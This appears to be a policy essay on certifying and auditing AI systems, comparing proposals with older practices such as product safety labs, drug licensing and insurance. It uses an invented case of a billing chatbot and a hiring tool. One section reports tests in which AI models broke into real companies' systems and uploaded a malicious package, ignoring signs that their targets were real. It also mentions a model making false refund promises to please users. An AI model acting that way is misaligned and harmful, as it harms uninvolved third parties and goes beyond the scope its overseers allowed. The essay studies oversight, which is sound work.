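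An evaluator who finds no gap in one version of a model also cannot assume that the next version will have none. Massengill made a similar assumption when it treated the good record of sulfanilamide tablets as evidence that the liquid was safe. A developer can change an AI model through further training, and outsiders may not be able to see the change, so a certificate needs to name the exact version and lapse when the developer replaces it.

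### Tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their intended environment.

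Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Anthropic was judging its own models, though it had little commercial reason to publish these findings.

The incidents can be read as failures of the laboratory. A fire laboratory burns foam in a chamber that contains the fire, and a cybersecurity tester must likewise confirm that a model cannot reach anyone else's computers. An accreditor could check this before a test without judging the model. None of the victims had agreed to take part, so a careless evaluator could also face claims from strangers. The immunity in the federal discussion draft might prevent those strangers from recovering anything from an IVO.

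The incidents also exposed a fault in the models, which carried on with their attacks when the evidence suggested the companies were real. The testers learned this because the tests went wrong. If the simulations had been sealed, the testers would have recorded the successful attacks on imaginary companies that they had asked for. A certificate based on those tests could have described the models' hacking ability accurately and still missed this fault.

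Calculating a failure rate from the four incidents would require knowing the number of comparable tests in which nothing happened. The incidents also became public because the companies looked for them and chose to publish. California already requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). To learn from such reports, a certifier would need details of the model version, instructions and safeguards, and some measure of how much people had used the model.

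## Arguments and surveys on applying these practices to AI

No study has compared certified and uncertified AI systems, so proposals for certifying AI rely on analogies with older industries and on expert judgement. An analogy is useful only if the condition that made the older practice work also holds for AI.

One invented example can test most of the practices. An electricity supplier uses a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about their bills, and a certifier has tested the model for that job. The developer updates the model every month. In March an update makes it agree too readily with customers, and it starts promising refunds that the supplier does not owe. A recruitment firm has also built the same model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and mentions the certificate in its brochure. From the start, the tool has marked down applicants with gaps in their careers,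 many of them mothers.

### Testing for foreseeable misuse

Misuse tests worked for products that people misused in much the same few ways in every household. AI partly meets this condition. Customers who try to talk a chatbot into a refund borrow one another's tricks, and certifiers can use published tricks as test cases. A tester can also have a second model write and run thousands of hostile conversations overnight, which costs far less than testing ladders until they break. Even the reuse in hiring is foreseeable, because companies already sell AI tools for that purpose.

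There may be too many combinations of use, user and language to test each one. If a certifier lists 50 uses, 20 kinds of user and 10 languages, there are 10,000 situations. Putting an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in each would take 3,000 tests without a failure, or 30 million tests in total for one version of the model. That overstates the work, since a model that refuses a request in Spanish will often refuse it in Italian, but nobody knows beforehand in which situations the model will behave alike.

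Long conversations add to the problem. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* says that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over hundreds of turns. Fathom has a reason to criticize existing tests, but the claim is plausible because everything a user has typed so far can influence the next answer.

Guide 51 ranks design changes above warnings, and applying that order to AI partly solves the problem. If the supplier's software stops the model from paying out more than £20 without a person's approval, no trick will extract more, and the certifier can test the limit instead of every trick. The limit does not stop the model from making false promises, and it does not help with the hiring tool, where the harm comes from how the model judges an application.

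### One use or the whole company

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version of a system in one defined service, and would list the permitted uses, the excluded uses and the people who make the final decisions. They point out that the same model might both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need an outside evaluation. The recruitment firm's brochure would be misleading under their rule.

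A certificate with a narrow scope protects people if the product mostly stays in the use that the certifier tested, and if those who rely on it can tell when it is being used for something else. A programmer can move a model from billing to hiring in an afternoon, and the applicants never see the certificate. The certificate is still accurate because it covers only billing, but the applicants are unprotected unless someone is also required to evaluate the hiring tool. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide which uses need evaluation, using criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm would be and how vulnerable the affected people are.

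In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the developer as a whole. Their auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They argue that a developer can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, and that a sound test of one component can be misleading about the whole system.

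A company-wide audit might discover that the developer releases monthly updates without checking for invented promises. It would probably miss that another firm's product marks down career gaps. It also depends on the assumption that companies with good procedures do less harm, and the evidence on this from ISO certificates is mixed.

The two approaches are compatible, but few people are qualified to do either, so whichever the law requires first is likely to occupy most of these people. So far American laws have favoured audits of the largest developers.

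A law, like a certificate, can be too narrow in scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public.

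Widening the scope is not enough, because a certifier may have no reliable test for the added claims. A certificate that says "fair to all applicants" is less useful than one that lists the comparisons the certifier made.

### Licensing each use

A drug-style licence for AI would require the recruitment firm to show that its tool worked for hiring before selling it. The firm could not rely on the electricity supplier's certificate, and the regulator could order further studies or withdraw the licence. The firm, which has the data, would have to produce the evidence instead of job applicants.

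Drug licensing is manageable partly because there are few new drugs. The FDA approved about 22 a year from 2001 through 2010, and a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades. If companies put a model to 10,000 new uses a year and each review took two people a month, the regulator would need about 1,700 reviewers, not counting those needed to review updates. Limiting licences to uses such as hiring, lending and diagnosis would reduce the number of reviews, though regulators would have to decide where each category ended.

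Medicine also has doctors, who take responsibility for off-label uses. Using a model certified for billing questions to rank job applicants is like an off-label use, but no trained professional has to approve it. If the developer lets anyone download the model, no one fills the pharmacist's role either. Licensing could still work against a recruitment firm that sells openly, but much less well against an employer that quietly runs its own copy.

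Kalkar and colleagues treat verifiers' findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Verifiers would not license AI, and the decision would stay with regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. A school and a bank could therefore reach different decisions from the same report, but nobody would have to act on an unfavorable one.

### Retesting after each update

Certifiers could keep up with changes to ladders because manufacturers made few changes and could describe each one. Leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The model in the example changes every month. If a full evaluation takes three weeks and the developer releases each version without waiting for the result, the version in use will have a current certificate for about nine days in every thirty.

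Requiring the developer to hold each update until the certifier has finished would delay security repairs and leave customers using a model with a known weakness. One compromise would be to rerun the old tests automatically within hours, carry out the full review less often, and release urgent repairs under a provisional certificate.

Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents when they occur, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer held. This would help the supplier only if someone kept a public register of lapsed findings, because the copy in the recruitment firm's brochure would not show that a finding had lapsed.

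Rerunning the tests would catch the March fault if the original set included cases of customers pressing for refunds. It would not catch the hiring fault, because the tests contain no job applications and no update introduced that fault. A model that passes every rerun may still become less safe as users discover new tricks, so the tests need revising even when the model stays the same.

### Injury reports and shared flaws

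UL learned about hair dryers in baths because the deaths were easy to recognise and a public agency counted them. The refund fault is also easy to recognise, although no public agency counts the cases. Customers will complain when the money does not arrive, and the supplier can look up the conversation. The recruitment fault is harder to recognise because a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection. Finding it would require comparing the scores of many applicants, which the recruitment firm could do but might prefer not to.

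Once somebody has recognised a fault, AI has a large advantage over physical products, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone in a day. The earlier estimate for the harm after the first reports was d × (T + L/2), where d is the harm per year, T the years until the certifier requires a correction, and L the life of the old units. L might be eight years for a hair dryer, but it is almost zero for a model on the developer's servers. With ten injuries a year and a five-year delay, the total falls from 90 to 50. If the certifier requires the correction after three months instead, the total is between two and three. None of this applies to downloaded models, since people can keep using old copies for as long as they like.

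*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers to build a shared database that combines their own claims with public reports of AI incidents. It also calls for the US government to require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like NASA's for aviation. One precedent it cites is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safety advice. The paper credits the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

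Sharing reports may be even more valuable for AI, because products built on the same model can inherit the same flaw. The tendency to please users that produced false refunds might also lead the hiring tool to accept whatever an applicant claims, so the recruitment firm would want to know about the refunds even though it doesn't sell electricity.

However, a detailed public report can teach attackers how to exploit a flaw before anyone has fixed it, and companies may report less if they expect lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving standards writers and policymakers anonymous, combined reports of recurring failures. Anonymity protects the companies, but the combined reports may be too vague for the recruitment firm to recognise its own problem. A private warning to every company that uses the model would be more useful, and the developer could send one because it has the list of customers.

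Outsiders also find flaws, sometimes by breaking a developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided that auditors follow established good practice. Without that condition, a careless test could affect a real company and leave nobody liable.

### Refusing to certify

UL's refusal to certify turkey fryers had limited effect because shops could sell them anyway and a rival was willing to certify them. Similarly, an AI company can usually sell a model without a certificate, and if it wants one, it can try another certifier.

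Buyers could make a refusal to certify matter more by requiring audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this for the frontier AI they purchase, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that failed to get a satisfactory audit would then lose sales.

Refusing to certify a product is most defensible when no good test exists. If the certifier cannot measure whether a hiring tool treats career gaps fairly, a pass based on an easier test would mislead employers. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding data.

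CSA's argument about fryers counts against refusing, since the recruitment firm may sell the tool anyway. Publishing the reasons for a refusal would preserve some influence, but the confidentiality rules of ISO/IEC 17065 would require the contract to allow it. A refusal also does not affect a firm that never applies and instead quotes somebody else's certificate.

### Records that an inspector can check

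Good Laboratory Practice worked when the FDA could compare a laboratory's report with its original records. AI tests are in one way easier to check than animal studies, because an inspector can put the same questions to a stored copy of the model, whereas nobody could repeat Industrial Bio-Test's studies on the same mice.

The answers will vary between tests, so the inspector has to compare failure rates. Suppose a certifier reports 60 failures in 3,000 questions, or 2%. If nothing is wrong, the number of failures in a repeat test will usually be within about 21 of the first. A repeat with 70 failures would be unremarkable, but 120 would suggest a different model, different settings or a false report. The check works only if the developer keeps the old version of the model and the certifier has recorded exactly how it ran the test.

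A certifier can also mislead without inventing anything, by leaving out the questions that the model failed. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, explain any later changes, and report planned tests separately from further exploration. The plan would resemble the study plan that GLP requires.

A developer might still show the auditor something other than what it sells, as PIP did with its silicone. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust. The first corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon reach the second, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally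 feasible.

Unlike the records of a rat study, open records of AI tests may contain customers' private messages, trade secrets or working instructions for an attack, so inspectors would often have to read them in a controlled setting. In the example, perfect records of billing questions would prove that the certifier had tested honestly, but they would contain nothing about job applicants.

### Pooled payment and assigned evaluators

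The Gujarat scheme combined random assignment and central payment of auditors with repeat measurements by a second team. Most AI proposals adopt the first two parts, and how closely they follow the original depends on the details.

Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of the companies and the evaluators would choose an evaluator from qualified bidders, taking into account how well each had done in earlier quality reviews. A company could object that its evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the result. It would also set aside money for repeat evaluations, which could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat measurements.

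The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by a voluntary industry fee. A voluntary fee is presumably easier to get through Congress, but it lets the developers with the most to hide stay out. The scheme could still work if buyers treated staying out as a bad sign, but otherwise it would mostly examine developers who expected to do well.

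The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be independent and expert, so private auditors should do the technical work under government oversight. This is a reasonable response to the loss of expertise but less convincing on independence, since a government that can pressure an agency might also pressure a federal clearinghouse.

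Evidence from New York's car-testing stations suggests that competition lowers standards, at least when customers choose the tester, whereas Fathom expects competition among verifiers to raise them. Competition might raise standards if an administrator awarded assignments based on the quality of past work, but neither the car tests nor the Gujarat experiment used that arrangement.

Kalkar and colleagues cite drug companies' fees to the FDA as one example to follow. Those fees came with review deadlines, and developers that release a model every two months would ask an AI fund for deadlines too.

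Under the same proposal, an evaluator could not earn more by finding more failures. This removes the temptation to pad a report with trivial faults, but an evaluator assigned to the billing chatbot who notices the hiring tool would also earn nothing extra for looking into it. A separate prize for newly discovered uses, judged by a different panel, might solve this without distorting the main evaluation.

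### Insurers and courts

An insurer has to pay for a harm that nobody foresaw, unless the policy excludes it. This is the best reason to involve insurers in AI standards. Many existing policies don't mention AI, and Trout and colleagues write that insurers may already be covering much AI risk without pricing it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer explicit AI cover and help develop standards for AI agents, as fire insurers did for electricity through UL. Their lead author works for the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, and the proposal would be good for that company's business.

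Fire insurers could learn from a steady supply of similar fires. Trout and colleagues concede that past losses are a poor guide to AI, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. They suggest that insurers use test scores in place of some of the missing loss data. But a price based on those scores will not account for hiring if the tests leave it out.

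Many AI losses may also occur at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and rarely more than twenty. But if 270 of them use the same model and a faulty update harms them all, the insurer owes $270 million at once. This is a realistic worry, since Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments.

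For that reason they advise insurers to consider excluding, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. The refund fault began with the developer's update, so the electricity supplier might not be covered for it, and its insurer would then have no reason to look for such faults. The exclusion may be necessary to keep insurers solvent, but it removes much of what made them useful to UL.

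Rejected applicants could sue the recruitment firm, but only if they found out how the tool had ranked them. If they sued the certifier, it could reply that it had never agreed to assess hiring, much as UL did in the asbestos case. Fathom lists protection from lawsuits among the possible rewards for developers that agree to verification. This might encourage more developers to take part, but applicants could lose their only remedy, the danger the Center for Democracy and Technology describes.

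### What experts said when asked

The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study that had to cover the cost of an independent verification system and, if the commission in charge recommended such a system, whether the state could license the verifiers. Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) of Virginia State University prepared a report for the commission, including a survey.

Kalkar and colleagues report that the respondents thought verification organisations were valuable mainly for high-risk uses, where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or existing oversight was inadequate. By that standard, the hiring tool would need an outside verifier, but the billing chatbot probably would not. The respondents rated verification organisations combined with other mechanisms at least as highly for catching real harms as the organisations alone. They considered technical expertise the most important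 condition for credible verification.

Kalkar and colleagues do not report how many people responded or how the questions were worded, so their summary cannot show how widespread these opinions were.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (December 2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts judged whether each measure would reduce serious risks in four areas and whether it was technically feasible. Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. Each had more than 60% agreement in all four areas, and more than 40% of the experts included it in their preferred combination of measures.

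Experts who agree that outside audits would help may still disagree about who should pay for them and how broad they should be. They may also be drawing on the same few ideas. Two people who wrote the 2024 survey also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and eleven people contributed to both that paper and *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Contributors did not have to endorse everything in either document, but agreement among three publications from overlapping groups is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

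Kalkar and colleagues cite a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. This is good evidence that a law would be popular, but no evidence that the audits would find faults.

Even people with money at stake can be poorly informed. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The figures do not strictly conflict, since "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", but the gap is large enough to make the underwriters' confidence doubtful.

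Analogies with other industries need the same care. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts AI with cars, toys, aircraft, drugs and company accounts, all of which it describes as subject to outside checks. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles' compliance with federal safety standards, and drug companies run or commission most of the studies that regulators review. Analogies can still show that something is possible, though they can't be used to estimate results such as how many faulty hiring tools an audit would catch. Companies have long shown trade secrets to auditors and testing laboratories, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to keep evaluators out.

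Small trials have begun to address that question. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a method that combines interviews, a rubric for judging how the system was built and how well it works, and a standard report. They applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found problems specific to each system. Because the method includes interviews with the people a system affects, it might also be more likely than a technical test to uncover the treatment of career gaps. But the trial covered only two systems and did not test whether better procedures lead to less harm. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

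Researchers could compare the practices directly without waiting for years of injury data. They could plant known faults in several AI systems, including ones like the false refunds and the marking down of career gaps, and randomly assign evaluators to different practices. Kalkar and colleagues already suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are simulated. The results would show which faults each practice finds and what it costs, but only for faults the researchers thought to plant.
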